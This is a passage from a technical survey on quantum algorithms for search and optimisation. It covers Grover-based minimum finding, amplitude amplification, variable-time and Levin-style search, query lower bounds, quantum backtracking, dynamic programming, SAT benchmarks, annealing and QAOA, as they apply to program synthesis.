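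Replacing a threshold of rank r takes up to about (9/2)√(N/(r − 1)) rounds, because r − 1 candidates beat it. Multiplying by 1/r and summing over all ranks gives an average of at most 11.25√N rounds, plus a small term for preparing the searches. Most of these rounds go into the last few improvements, when few better candidates remain. Dürr and Høyer allow twice the average, which finds the best candidate with probability at least 1/2. For 40-bit programs, that is about 24 million rounds, compared with 1.1 trillion classical evaluations.

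The searcher can also stop at a good candidate instead of finding the best one. The version of the algorithm in *Quantum algorithms for optimizers* (2024) takes the total number of evaluations as an input and always uses the best candidate found so far as the threshold. The same sum over ranks shows that reaching the best K candidates takes on the order of √(N/K) rounds. Reaching the top one-millionth of candidates takes several thousand rounds, while random sampling needs about a million evaluations.

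Minimum finding applied to a neural network would return the weights with the lowest loss, without getting stuck at a setting that is only better than its neighbours. But a model with a billion 16-bit weights would need about 2^8,000,000,000 rounds, more than any computer could carry out. A practical training method therefore has to use more information about the loss than its value at each setting.

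### Amplitude amplification

Grover's algorithm starts from a superposition in which all programs are equally likely. Brassard, Høyer and colleagues (2000) showed in *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation* that the search can instead start from any procedure that proposes candidates. The survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023) calls the resulting method, amplitude amplification, one of the most widely used building blocks of quantum algorithms.

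If a proposer produces a passing program with probability p, a classical searcher runs it about 1/p times to find a passing one. In the quantum version, the proposer replaces the Hadamard gates. Each round flips the signs of the passing programs, runs the proposer backwards, flips the sign of every state except the all-zero one, and runs the proposer forwards again. The geometry is the same as before, with sin²θ = p, so about (π/4)/√p rounds are enough. Brassard and colleagues also give a version for unknown p, whose average number of rounds is still proportional to 1/√p.

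The square root comes from the relation between amplitudes and probabilities. Each classical try adds about p to the probability of success. Each quantum round adds about 2√p to the amplitude, and the search ends when the amplitude is close to 1.

The proposer has to run backwards, so it must be a reversible circuit without measurements. It can still use random bits to generate candidates. Its input is then a superposition of all possible random bits, and the search looks for those that lead to a passing program. Brassard and colleagues use amplification in this way to speed up a broad class of classical heuristics. They note that a good heuristic often beats plain quantum search. For example, Grover's algorithm needs about 840 million rounds to find one passing program among 2^60, while a proposer that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 tries on a classical computer.

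### Why a better guide leaves less to gain

Amplification helps most when the proposer is poor. With m rounds, the quantum computer runs the proposer 2m + 1 times, once to prepare the first state and twice per round.

| Success probability p | Classical tries, on average | Quantum rounds | Quantum runs of the proposer | Tries divided by runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000,000,000,000 | 785,398 | 1,570,797 | 637,000 |
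| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 785 | 1,571 | 637 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 78 | 157 | 64 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 7 | 15 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 |

Making the proposer 100 times better cuts the quantum advantage by a factor of about ten. At p = 1/2 the advantage disappears, because one round turns the arrow from 45° to 135° and leaves the probability of success unchanged.

The last column gives only the number of runs, and each run takes far more resources on a quantum computer than on an ordinary one. If the proposer is a language model with a billion weights that writes programs of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), one run takes around 10^12 multiplications. Each multiplication takes roughly 250 Toffoli gates, so one run takes 2.5 × 10^14 gates. For p = 1/100, the quantum search would need 15 runs, or about 4 × 10^15 Toffoli gates, to replace 100 ordinary runs of the model.

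Language-model-guided searches such as AlphaEvolve also proceed in stages. If one proposal in ten improves on its parent program, amplification needs five runs of the proposer per improvement instead of ten. A chain of a hundred improvements then takes 500 runs instead of 1,000. The square-root speedup applies to each stage separately, so a long search made of easy stages like these gains only a factor of two.

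The quantum speedup can look larger when averaged over many problems. *Quantum search with advice* (Montanaro, 2009) considers a searcher who knows the probability that each of N candidates is the single solution. The best classical strategy tests the candidates in order of decreasing probability. If the x-th candidate in this order has probability p_x, this takes Σ p_x × x queries on average, where Σ means a sum over all x. Montanaro's quantum algorithm divides the ordered list into blocks, each about 2.7 times as long as the one before, and runs Grover's algorithm on each in turn. It takes on the order of Σ p_x × √x queries on average, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

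For some probability distributions, the average gain is far more than quadratic. If p_x is proportional to x^(−1.75) and N is 2^40, the classical average is about 2,100 queries, while Montanaro's bound gives at most 20 for the quantum algorithm. As N grows, the classical average increases without limit and the quantum average stays constant. The first candidate is right 51% of the time in this example, and the classical average is high only because of rare problems whose solution is very far down the list. On any single problem with the solution at position x, classical search still takes x queries and quantum search about √x. With a good guide, quantum search therefore gains little on typical problems, but it can considerably reduce the number of queries needed for the rare ones.

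Montanaro also shows that drawing candidates at random with these probabilities is no faster on average than exhaustive search, because the searcher keeps redrawing likely candidates that have already failed. A solution with probability p_x takes 1/p_x draws on average, and averaging over all solutions gives Σ p_x × (1/p_x) = N. A quantum computer that can prepare the probabilities as a superposition needs about 1/√p_x rounds for the same solution, so its advantage over repeated sampling is larger than its advantage over an ordered list.

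### Candidates with different running times

A fixed circuit makes every query as long as its slowest branch, which is a serious handicap when most programs stop early. Ambainis, in *Quantum search with variable times*, reduces this cost. If checking candidate i takes t_i steps, and the designer knows these times in advance, his algorithm searches all N candidates in a time proportional to

√(t₁² + t₂² + … + t_N²).

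The algorithm sorts the candidates into groups with similar times, applies Grover's algorithm within each group, and then runs a smaller search over the groups. Ambainis also proves that no variable-time search can be faster by more than a constant factor.

Suppose that 2% of the programs run up to a limit of 1,000 steps and the rest stop almost at once. A classical search takes an average of 20 steps per program. Plain Grover search takes 1,000 steps in each of about √N rounds. Under the formula above, variable-time search replaces the 1,000 with the square root of the average squared time, which is about 141. This recovers most of the loss but not all of it, because squaring gives the slow programs extra weight.

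In program search, nobody knows the running times beforehand. *Improved Algorithm and Lower Bound for Variable Time Quantum Search* (Ambainis, Kokainis and Vihrovs, 2023) gives a method that needs only an upper bound on the sum of the squared times. The computer first runs all candidates for a time that at most a ninth of them can exceed. One round of amplification then roughly triples the amplitude of every candidate that has passed or is still running. The computer runs the checks again with three times the limit, amplifies again, and so on. It makes no measurement between stages, so the superposition survives. The method takes longer than the formula for known times by a factor of about log N. Ambainis and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable, so searching with unknown times is strictly harder.

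If the number of solutions is also unknown, Ambainis and colleagues run the method with smaller and smaller guesses for that number, repeating all the earlier guesses before each new one. *Near-Optimal Separations of Certificate Complexity from Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity* (2026) uses a similar schedule and bounds its expected complexity, which is lower by a factor of √m for m solutions, apart from a logarithmic term. In *Loop Composition in Quantum Algorithms*, Jeffery, Mamindlapally and Nguetsa Tankeu (2026) note that the circuit model treats every quantum algorithm as a straight-line program, which makes it awkward to run subroutines of different lengths in superposition. They model the branches with quantum walks, the quantum counterpart of random walks. When applied to Grover's algorithm, this way of combining branches by itself gives a slower variable-time search than earlier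 methods.

### A quantum version of Levin search

Levin search gives each program of length l a fraction 2^(-l) of the computing time, so it finds a program that needs t steps after about 2^l × t steps in total. The derivation below applies Ambainis's theorem to Levin's method, with different time limits, to work out what a quantum computer would gain. This derivation does not come from a published paper.

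In a round with parameter T, each program of length l runs for at most T × 2^(-l/2) steps. There are at most 2^l programs of length l, so Grover's algorithm needs about 2^(l/2) runs to search them. Searching one length after another would therefore take at most about T steps for each length, since the number of runs times the steps per run is T.

Ambainis's algorithm combines the lengths in less time. The square of each limit is T² × 2^(-l). Because the programs form a prefix-free code, the numbers 2^(-l) add up to at most 1, so the squares add up to at most T². The whole round then takes time proportional to T, the square root of that bound.

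A program of length l that needs t steps finishes once T × 2^(-l/2) reaches t, which happens at T = 2^(l/2) × t. If T doubles after each failed round, the earlier rounds add only a constant factor, so the total is on the order of 2^(l/2) × t.

| Program | Classical Levin search | Quantum Levin search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, 1,000 steps | about 10^9 steps | about 10^6 steps |
| 40 bits, 1,000 steps | about 10^15 steps | about 10^9 steps |
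| 400 bits, 1,000 steps | about 10^123 steps | about 10^63 steps |

These figures leave out constant factors and the overhead of running the programs reversibly. A quantum computer can find programs twice as long in the same number of steps, so the billion steps a classical computer needs to find a 20-bit program are enough to find a 40-bit one. In the sorting example, all programs have n bits, so the method becomes plain Grover search.

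Keeping Levin's original limits of T × 2^(-l) would lose the speedup, because most of the time would go into a few short programs that run for very long, and quantum search does not shorten a single long computation. Suppose that some 10-bit program runs forever, so that it uses its full limit of T/1,024 steps in each round. By Ambainis's lower bound, the round must then take a time at least proportional to T/1,024. A 40-bit program that needs t steps finishes only when T reaches 2^40 × t, so the search takes on the order of 2^30 × t steps or more, compared with 2^20 × t under the new limits. The gap widens for longer programs, because each extra bit still doubles the number of steps under the original limits.

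The change also affects which program the search finds first. *Algorithmic Information Theory* defines a program's Levin complexity as its length plus the logarithm of its running time. The logarithm of Levin search's total running time is the smallest such sum among the programs that solve the problem. The quantum version counts only half the length, so it takes two extra bits, rather than one, to lengthen the search as much as doubling the program's running time would. Suppose a 20-bit program solves a problem in a million steps and a 40-bit program solves it in a thousand. Classical Levin search finds the short program about a thousand times sooner than it would find the long one. The quantum version would take about as long to find either, so it is more likely to return long, fast programs.

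The same derivation works for any other way of assigning probabilities to programs, including one learned from earlier problems. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives a program with probability P a time limit of P × T. If the limit is √P × T instead, the squares of the limits again add up to at most T², and the search time falls from t/P to about t/√P. As with any proposer, the gain shrinks as P grows. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a quadratic speedup for a related task, estimating a time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior.

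### Why the square root is the limit

No algorithm that uses only the checker's answers can turn this quadratic speedup into an exponential one. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved this in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*. They compared two runs of the same algorithm, one in which the checker fails every program and one in which it passes only a single program y. An algorithm that finds y must end in clearly different states in the two runs.

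Both runs begin in the same state and apply the same operations between queries. Applying the same quantum operation to two states does not change the distance between them, so only the queries can increase it. A query acts differently in the two runs only on the part of the superposition that tests y. If that part has amplitude a, one run changes it to −a and the other leaves it alone, so each query increases the distance by at most 2|a|.

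The algorithm does not know y, so it cannot give y a large amplitude in advance. The squared amplitudes of all N programs add up to at most 1 in each query, which leaves a typical program with an amplitude of about 1/√N. After q queries, the distance between the two states is therefore at most about 2q/√N for a typical y. A measurement can reliably tell them apart only once this distance is around 1, which requires a number of queries proportional to √N. An algorithm could favour a few programs, but it would then do worse on the others.

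In Zalka's central inequality, the squared distances for all N possible choices of y add up to at most 4q². An algorithm that always succeeds needs a total of nearly 2N, so q must be at least about √(N/2). For 40-bit programs this is about 741,000 queries, already close to the 823,549 rounds that Grover's algorithm needs.

Zalka closes the remaining gap by tightening the inequality. For any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, Grover's algorithm has the highest probability of success that quantum mechanics allows. With eight candidates and one query, for example, no quantum algorithm can succeed with probability above 78.1%. Intermediate measurements do not help, because a larger quantum computer could always make them at the end with no extra queries.

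A quantum search that relies only on the checker's answers can therefore cover programs at most about twice as long as a classical search can with the same number of queries. Better gates or a different choice of superposition can't change this limit.

### Parallel machines

If k classical computers each take an equal share of the N programs, they finish the search k times faster than one would. Splitting the search among k quantum computers makes it only √k times faster, because each computer still needs about (π/4)√(N/k) rounds to search its N/k programs.

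Zalka proves that no cleverer arrangement of the machines helps, even if they share entangled qubits. With k checkers working at once for q time steps, the total squared distance in his inequality is at most 4q²k. Using k times as much hardware therefore cuts the search time by only a factor of √k.

| Computers of each kind | Rounds on each quantum computer | Tests on each classical computer, on average | Ratio |
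|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 823,549 | 550 billion | 670,000 |
| 100 | 82,355 | 5.5 billion | 67,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,235 | 55 million | 6,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 824 | 550,000 | 670 |

The figures are for one passing program among 2^40. At that size, each of a million classical computers needs fewer tests than a single quantum computer needs rounds.

This is because the amplitude builds up steadily within one uninterrupted run, but the probability of success is its square, which stays small for a long time. After a tenth of the usual number of rounds, the arrow has turned about 9° and the probability of success is only 2.4%. Ten such short runs together succeed about 22% of the time, whereas one full run almost always succeeds. A classical search can be split into ten short runs without loss, because together they can check the same candidates as one full run.

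This matters for program search because AI developers already test candidates on many machines at once. A quantum search keeps its full advantage only if it runs as one long sequence of rounds. Splitting it among more quantum computers speeds it up only by the square root of their number, so a hundred finish ten times sooner than one but make ten times as many queries in total.

### What the bound leaves open

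The theorem by Bennett and colleagues rules out only methods that treat the checker as a black box, which answers queries but reveals nothing about how it works. A real checker is code, and a search algorithm may be able to exploit what that code contains. Bennett and colleagues stress that their theorem does not prove that quantum computers need exponential time for NP-complete problems.

Some knowledge about the checker is too weak to help much. Suppose we know that each of the 2^n possible outputs comes from exactly one n-bit input, and we want to find the input that gives a particular output. Bennett and colleagues proved that if the outputs are assigned at random, a quantum computer still needs at least on the order of 2^(n/3) steps. They saw no evidence that the exponent 1/3 was fundamental and thought the true limit could be 2^(n/2) here too.

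Classical computers also benefit from being able to look inside the checker, and this is the basis of an objection to Grover's algorithm. Aaronson's blog post *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)* includes a reply by the physicist Xavier Waintal, who points out that the checker's source code exists whether or not anyone can read it under the theorem's assumptions. He and Miles Stoudenmire argue for comparing the two kinds of computer when both receive the same circuit.

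That is a fair standard for judging a practical speedup, and by it Grover's algorithm has already lost its advantage for some checkers. For 3-SAT with a large number of variables n, classical algorithms that inspect the problem's conditions take fewer steps than the 2^(n/2) queries that Grover's algorithm makes. But reading the checker's code helps only if someone knows how to use it. Translating a checker that interprets arbitrary programs into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the classical advantage may disappear. If neither a classical nor a quantum computer can use the code, the quadratic speedup in queries remains.

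A checker may also be able to reject a half-written program, for instance because the first instructions already produce a wrong output. One test then eliminates every way of finishing that program. The square-root bound does not cover a search that uses such tests.

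## Using the structure of the problem: backtracking, annealing and related methods

Classical solvers for hard search problems reject partial candidates, work out which choices the tests require, and record combinations that cannot work, so they rarely test complete candidates one at a time. A useful quantum method has to beat these solvers or speed them up.

### Program synthesis as a constraint problem

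Some synthesis tools translate the tests into a satisfiability (SAT) problem and pass it to a general solver. A SAT problem is a list of clauses about variables that are 0 or 1. Each clause offers alternatives, such as "x = 1 or y = 0", and the solver looks for values that satisfy every clause.

In a smaller version of the sorting task, the list has two bits, a and b, and the program only has to return the larger one. The program has two instructions. The first combines a and b into a new bit c, and the second combines c and a into the output. Each instruction is a table of four bits, so a program has n = 8 bits and there are 256 possible programs. g10 is the first instruction's result when a = 1 and b = 0, h01 is the second's result when c = 0 and a = 1, and the other table entries are named the same way.

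For the list (1, 0), the first instruction produces c = g10. If c is 0, the output is h01, and if c is 1, it is h11. The output has to be 1, which gives two clauses. The other lists work the same way:

| List | Required output | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | g00 = 1 or h00 = 0; g00 = 0 or h10 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | g01 = 1 or h00 = 1; g01 = 0 or h10 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | g10 = 1 or h01 = 1; g10 = 0 or h11 = 1 |
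| (1, 1) | 1 | g11 = 1 or h01 = 1; g11 = 0 or h11 = 1 |

Suppose the solver guesses g00 = 0. The first clause then forces h00 = 0, which forces g01 = 1, which forces h10 = 1, so one guess fixes four bits. Guessing g10 = 0 forces h01 = 1, and guessing g11 = 0 satisfies the remaining clauses, so the solver has a correct program after three guesses. Longer programs also need variables for the intermediate values, with a separate copy for each test, but all the tests share the program's bits.

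In this toy problem Grover's algorithm would also need only about three rounds, because 12 of the 256 programs pass. It falls behind on longer programs. Suppose a program has 60 bits and the tests leave an average of 1.3 values open for each successive bit instead of 2. A solver that drops each partial program as soon as it fails visits about 30 million partial programs. Grover's algorithm tests only complete programs, so it needs about 840 million rounds to find a single solution. Ignoring constant factors, it takes more steps than the solver whenever the number of surviving partial programs grows by less than a factor of √2 per bit.

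*Applying quantum algorithms to constraint satisfaction problems* (Campbell, Khurana and Montanaro, 2018) examines graph colouring, where connected points of a network must get different colours. It leaves Grover's algorithm out of the graph-colouring comparison because DSATUR, a standard classical program, was exponentially faster in practice.

### Quantum backtracking

Backtracking extends a partial candidate until it fails, then undoes the last choice and tries another. The partial candidates form a tree, with the empty candidate at the root. Grover's algorithm can't be applied directly to the ends of the branches, because they can't be listed without exploring the tree first. *Quantum walk speedup of backtracking algorithms* (Montanaro, 2015) gives a method that avoids this problem and explores a tree of T nodes in about √T steps. It needs only two subroutines, one to classify a partial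 candidate as a solution, a failure or undecided, and one to pick the next variable to fill in.

The algorithm is a quantum walk on the tree, starting at the root. Each step applies a reflection to every node together with its children, first for the nodes at even depth and then for those at odd depth. The reflection leaves a state unchanged if the amplitudes of the node and its children add up to zero. At a solution, the algorithm applies no reflection.

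If the tree contains a solution, there is a state that the walk never changes. This state has amplitude only on the path from the root to the solution, with the sign alternating at each level. At every node before the solution, the node's amplitude and its child's cancel, so the walk leaves the state unchanged. The path can end at the solution because no reflection acts there. In a tree without a solution, the path would have to end at an ordinary node, with no child's amplitude to cancel its own, so no such state exists.

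The algorithm tells the two cases apart with phase estimation, a procedure that measures how fast repeated steps change a state. It gives the root extra weight so that the starting state overlaps strongly with the state that the steps leave unchanged. For a tree of depth n, this takes on the order of √(Tn) steps and shows only whether a solution exists. To find the solution, the algorithm repeats the test on smaller and smaller subtrees, which takes on the order of √T × n^1.5 × log n steps in total.

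The extra factors matter for small trees. For the 60-bit example with 30 million nodes, the formula gives about 15 million steps, only about half as many as classical backtracking. With 10^12 nodes, it gives about 2.7 billion steps, a few hundred times fewer. These figures leave out constant factors and the overhead of making the subroutines reversible.

Montanaro notes that no quantum algorithm can search every tree of T nodes in fewer than about √T steps, since a tree can encode an unstructured search. His algorithm also explores the whole tree, while a classical one stops at the first solution, which it may find early. The number of steps in a later algorithm by Ambainis and Kokainis depends only on the part of the tree that the classical search would visit. Jarret and Wan (2017), in *Improved quantum backtracking algorithms using effective resistance estimates*, reduced the number of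 steps for trees with several solutions.

Branch and bound extends backtracking to problems where each solution has a score. For each partial candidate, the solver computes a limit on how good any completion could be, and drops the candidate if that limit is worse than the best score so far. *Quantum speedup of branch-and-bound algorithms* (Montanaro, 2019) gives a nearly quadratic speedup for any branch-and-bound algorithm. For one model of interacting magnetic spins, the estimated time falls from about 2^(0.79n) to about 2^(0.4n).

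### Quantum dynamic programming

Dynamic programming solves small parts of a problem, stores the results and combines them. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, has n! possible routes. Grover's algorithm would take about √(n!) steps to search them, but the classical Bellman–Held–Karp algorithm takes about n² × 2^n. It stores the best paths through small sets of cities and uses them to find the best paths through larger sets.

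Dynamic programming is hard to speed up with a quantum computer because each stage needs the results of the one before. *Quantum Speedups for Exponential-Time Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Ambainis, Balodis and colleagues, 2018) divides the work between classical dynamic programming and quantum search. In the simplest version for the travelling salesman problem, dynamic programming first builds a table of the best paths through all sets of about n/4 cities, of which there are roughly 1.755^n. A quantum search then looks for the best way to split the cities into halves and each half into quarters, using the table to look up the paths through each quarter. The search takes about 1.68^n steps, and shifting some work from the table to the search balances the two at 1.728^n steps.

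That exponent stood for more than seven years, until Miyamoto (2026), in *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More*, lowered it to 1.70961^n by cutting the tour into four paths of unequal size. For the longest of the four, the algorithm fills in only a randomly chosen part of the table. This part rarely contains the best path, so the algorithm uses amplitude amplification to raise the probability of success.

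| Problem | Best classical time cited | Quantum time |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 2^n | 1.728^n (2018), 1.710^n (2026) |
| Many problems of ordering n items | 2^n | 1.817^n |
| Graph bandwidth | 4.383^n | 2.946^n |
| Spin model, by branch and bound | 1.73^n | 1.32^n |

The figures leave out polynomial factors. The quantum algorithm for the travelling salesman falls well short of a full quadratic speedup, which would give 1.414^n. It also needs a very large quantum random access memory (QRAM), hardware that would let a quantum computer read many stored items in superposition. The algorithm's table has roughly 1.70961^n entries, or about 2 billion for 40 cities. Miyamoto also gives a version that uses about 1.40^n memory and 1.775^n time.

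Program search can seldom be divided this neatly. Unlike the best path through a set of cities, the best first half of a program depends on what comes after it, because the second half uses its results.

### Why modern SAT solvers are hard to beat

Since the 1990s, the best classical solvers have improved on plain backtracking with clause learning, in which the solver analyses each contradiction and adds a clause that prevents it from recurring. In the example above, g00 and g01 cannot both be 0, because the first two tests would then require different values of h00. A solver that runs into this contradiction adds the clause "g00 = 1 or g01 = 1", which excludes 64 of the 256 programs at once. It can also jump back over several choices that had nothing to do with the contradiction.

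Montanaro's walk has no obvious counterpart to clause learning. It explores the branches in superposition, and its subroutines may depend only on the partial candidate being checked. A clause learned in one branch cannot influence the others, because the branches of a superposition evolve independently. Storing the clause would also leave a record of the branch, which would destroy interference. A classical solver could learn clauses for a while, add them to the formula and pass it to a quantum computer, but the learning would then stop. In some hybrids, such as HyQSAT, which *QGCL* (2026) cites as a predecessor, a classical solver runs the search and uses a quantum device to guide it.

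Brehm and Weggemans (2024), in *Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure*, measured how much this matters. They used a method that Cade and colleagues developed in work including *Quantifying Grover speed-ups beyond asymptotic analysis* (2022). It runs a classical algorithm on each instance, records features such as the size of the tree and the number of solutions, and puts them into an explicit formula for the number of quantum queries, rather than comparing growth rates alone.

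Brehm and Weggemans generated k-SAT formulas, in which every clause has k alternatives, for k from 3 to 12. A parameter controlled how much structure each formula had, so some resembled industrial problems and others were completely random. The classical baseline was CaDiCaL 2.0, a leading clause-learning solver. The running time grows as 2^(sn), and the table gives their estimates of s for 11-SAT.

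| Method | High structure | Medium | Low | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | 0.080 | 0.432 | 0.507 | 0.563 |
| Quantum backtracking, detecting a solution | 0.282 | 0.368 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Quantum backtracking, finding a solution | 0.366 | 0.461 | 0.460 | 0.514 |
| Grover's algorithm | 0.509 | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.509 |

Structure in a problem helps the classical SAT solver CaDiCaL far more than it helps quantum backtracking, and it does not help Grover's algorithm at all. With a time limit of one day, CaDiCaL solved the largest instances in almost every setting. Grover's algorithm solved larger instances than CaDiCaL only on the least structured formulas, and only if the quantum computer could run many of its most resource-intensive gates in parallel. Quantum backtracking never solved the largest instances within the time limit.

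Campbell and colleagues had earlier estimated speedups of 1,000 to 100,000 times for problems that a quantum computer could solve in a day. They used completely random formulas, and their backtracking algorithm only detected whether a solution existed. The speedup disappeared once they included the classical computing needed for error correction.

A better way of choosing variables could shrink the quantum algorithm's search tree. Brehm and Weggemans calculated what this would take for 11-SAT with little structure. Even with a perfect quadratic speedup and no overhead from the better choices, one of their hardware scenarios required a classical backtracker that scales as 2^(0.4385n), which would already outperform CaDiCaL.

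Very little published work covers quantum algorithms made specifically for program synthesis or for superoptimisation, the search for the fastest program equivalent to a given one. Most work that combines the two fields instead uses classical search to improve quantum circuits, as in *Quartz* (2022) and *Synthesis of Compact and Expressive Quantum-Circuit Optimizations* (2026). The case for a quantum speedup of synthesis therefore rests mostly on general methods for SAT and optimisation. Formulas that come from program tests are highly structured, and the classical solvers in these benchmarks had their largest lead on highly structured formulas.

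### Quantum annealing and the energy gap

Quantum annealing treats the score as an energy, so the best candidate is the state of lowest energy, or ground state. The machine starts with a simple system whose ground state is the equal superposition of all candidates. Over a time T it changes the system gradually into one whose energies are the scores:

H(t) = (1 − t/T) × H_start + (t/T) × H_problem

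If the change is slow enough, the system stays in its ground state and a measurement at the end returns the best candidate. A common estimate of the time required is 1 divided by the square of the smallest gap between the lowest and second-lowest energies during the change. For a checker that only passes or fails candidates, with a single solution, the smallest gap is about 1/√N. At constant speed the process then takes about N steps, which is no better than classical search. It takes about √N steps only if the machine slows down when the gap is small.

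For most useful problems, nobody knows the smallest gap in advance. Matthew Hastings's short-path algorithm follows only part of the annealing path. It adds a small amount of the objective to the starting system, prepares the resulting ground state, and uses amplitude amplification to find the best candidate. Later work proved running times of 2^((1−c)n/2) for several problems, where c is a positive constant, which is slightly faster than Grover's algorithm.

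In *Dequantizing Short-Path Quantum Algorithms* (April 2026), Le Gall and Tamaki used the same assumptions to design a classical algorithm that samples a fairly good candidate and then searches its neighbourhood. The short-path speedup over this algorithm is less than quadratic. Ozgul and Chakrabarti responded in *Super-Quadratic Quantum Speedups for Combinatorial Optimization via Tilted Walks* (October 2026) with a quantum walk that starts from the same fairly good candidates and shifts amplitude towards those from which the neighbourhood search succeeds. They proved a more than quadratic speedup over the classical algorithm for two families of constraint problems. All of these algorithms still take exponential time.

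Simulated annealing is a classical method that makes small random changes to a candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it escape dead ends. Mario Szegedy proved in 2004 that a quantum walk can detect whether a solution exists in about the square root of the number of steps that a classical random process with fixed rules needs to reach one. Brehm and Weggemans explain that the general result covers only detection, not finding a solution, and requires a starting superposition over the entire graph of candidates.

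### What annealing machines have achieved

D-Wave sells quantum annealers. Its Advantage2 has over 4,400 qubits, each connected to 20 others, according to *When Does Quantum Annealing Outperform Classical Methods?* (2026). Problems have to be written as an energy that is a sum of terms, each involving at most two bits. If a problem needs connections that the chip lacks, several qubits have to represent one variable. Encoding a program checker would also require extra variables for its intermediate values, as in a translation to SAT.

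Benchmark results depend heavily on which classical algorithm the quantum annealer is compared with. *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (Lidar, 2017) reports that a D-Wave machine scaled better than simulated annealing on specially constructed problems. But simulated quantum annealing, a classical algorithm that imitates the quantum process, scaled better than both. In *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing* (2024), Munoz-Bauza and Lidar found an advantage over PT-ICM, a strong classical method. The annealer's running time grew almost linearly with problem size at a stricter accuracy target than PT-ICM could manage. This result applies only to approximate solutions, whereas a program usually has to pass every test.

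In *Quantum-inspired dynamical models on quantum and classical annealers* (2025), the Advantage2 annealer's time to a reliable answer grew much more slowly with problem size than its predecessor's, but the classical solver VeloxQ was still faster than both. *Comparative Studies of Quantum Annealing, Digital Annealing, and Classical Solvers* (2025) collects mixed results. An annealer scaled worse than the commercial solver Gurobi on chemical reaction pathways, while a D-Wave hybrid, which combines an annealer with classical processing, slightly outperformed a classical solver on factory scheduling at Pfizer. The Pfizer test does not show how much the quantum part contributed.

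Annealers have also handled small machine-learning tasks. *Layer-wise QUBO-Based Training of CNN Classifiers for Quantum Annealing* (2026) lists several earlier experiments:

| Task | Machine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits of 7 × 6 pixels, 4 classes | D-Wave 2X | 90% |
| Presence of trees in aerial images | D-Wave 2X | 91.7% |
| MNIST digits of 28 × 28 pixels, 10 classes, with a classical network compressing the images first | D-Wave 2000Q | 72% |

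Small classical networks classify about 98% of MNIST digits correctly. These annealing experiments used specialized models, such as Boltzmann machines, which learn from samples the annealer draws. They did not search directly for the weights of an ordinary neural network. In *Beyond Optimization* (2026), a D-Wave machine classified images more accurately than a linear classifier, one of the weakest classical methods.

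### QAOA

The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA) replaces the gradual change of annealing with a short sequence of gates. It starts with an equal superposition of all candidates and applies p layers, each with two steps. The first rotates each candidate's amplitude in the complex plane by an angle proportional to its score. The second mixes the amplitudes of candidates that differ in one bit. With well-chosen angles, the amplitudes of good candidates reinforce each other.

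QAOA is a heuristic, so it has no general guarantee. The best evidence for it comes from random 8-SAT with about 176 clauses per variable, close to the point where most formulas stop having solutions. Boulebnane and Montanaro derived a formula for QAOA's average probability of success on these problems. With p layers and n variables, the probability falls approximately as 2^(−0.69 × p^(−0.32) × n), where the dependence on p is a fit to calculated values. Amplitude amplification halves the exponent in the number of runs needed to find a solution.

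Their first comparison used the classical solver WalkSATlm. Omanakuttan, He and colleagues (2025) repeated it with faster software and more solvers in *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm*. The best solver was Sparrow, which changes one variable at a time. The table combines their figures with those in a review of quantum speedups, *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The 623-layer figures follow from the fitted formula.

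| Method for random 8-SAT | Growth of running time |
|---|---|
| WalkSATlm, earlier benchmark | 1.25^n |
| WalkSATlm, optimised software | 1.15^n |
| Sparrow | 1.13^n |
| QAOA, 14 layers | 1.23^n |
| QAOA, 14 layers, with amplitude amplification | 1.11^n |
| QAOA, 623 layers | 1.06^n |
| QAOA, 623 layers, with amplitude amplification | 1.03^n |

With 14 layers, QAOA outperforms the earlier WalkSATlm benchmark but does clearly worse than Sparrow unless it is combined with amplitude amplification. QAOA alone needs about 72 layers to scale better than Sparrow, according to the fitted formula. Omanakuttan and colleagues estimate that the 623-layer version with amplification would match Sparrow's run time at 179 variables, where both would take about 15 hours.

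The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 changes this comparison for very large n. The usual conversion turns each 8-SAT clause into six 3-SAT clauses with five new variables. At 176 clauses per variable, the resulting formula has about 881 variables for each original one, so the number of variables is still proportional to n. The new classical algorithm therefore also solves these 8-SAT problems in time 2^o(n), which is eventually faster than 1.03^n and every other fixed exponential. This may happen only at sizes far beyond practical use, so benchmarks at moderate sizes remain informative.

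QAOA may also do better on random 8-SAT than on most other problems. *Applying the quantum approximate optimization algorithm to general constraint satisfaction problems* (Boulebnane, Ciudad-Alañón and colleagues, 2024) compares the calculated performance of one-layer QAOA on many types of random constraint problem with the measured running time of the solver MapleSAT. Random k-SAT looked the most promising. *Mechanism of Efficacy in QAOA for Random k-SAT* (2026) argues that QAOA can solve typical formulas with a number of layers that grows as n², but this applies only to formulas whose number of clauses grows faster than n, which excludes those near the hardest point.

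A second test case is the low autocorrelation binary sequences (LABS) problem, which is useful for radar. The task is to find a sequence of +1s and −1s that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible. For each shift, one multiplies each pair of overlapping entries and adds up the products. The score is the sum of the squares of these totals. The sequence (+1, +1, −1) gives 0 for a shift of one and −1 for a shift of two, so its score is 1. Each length has only one instance, so researchers cannot pick favourable ones.

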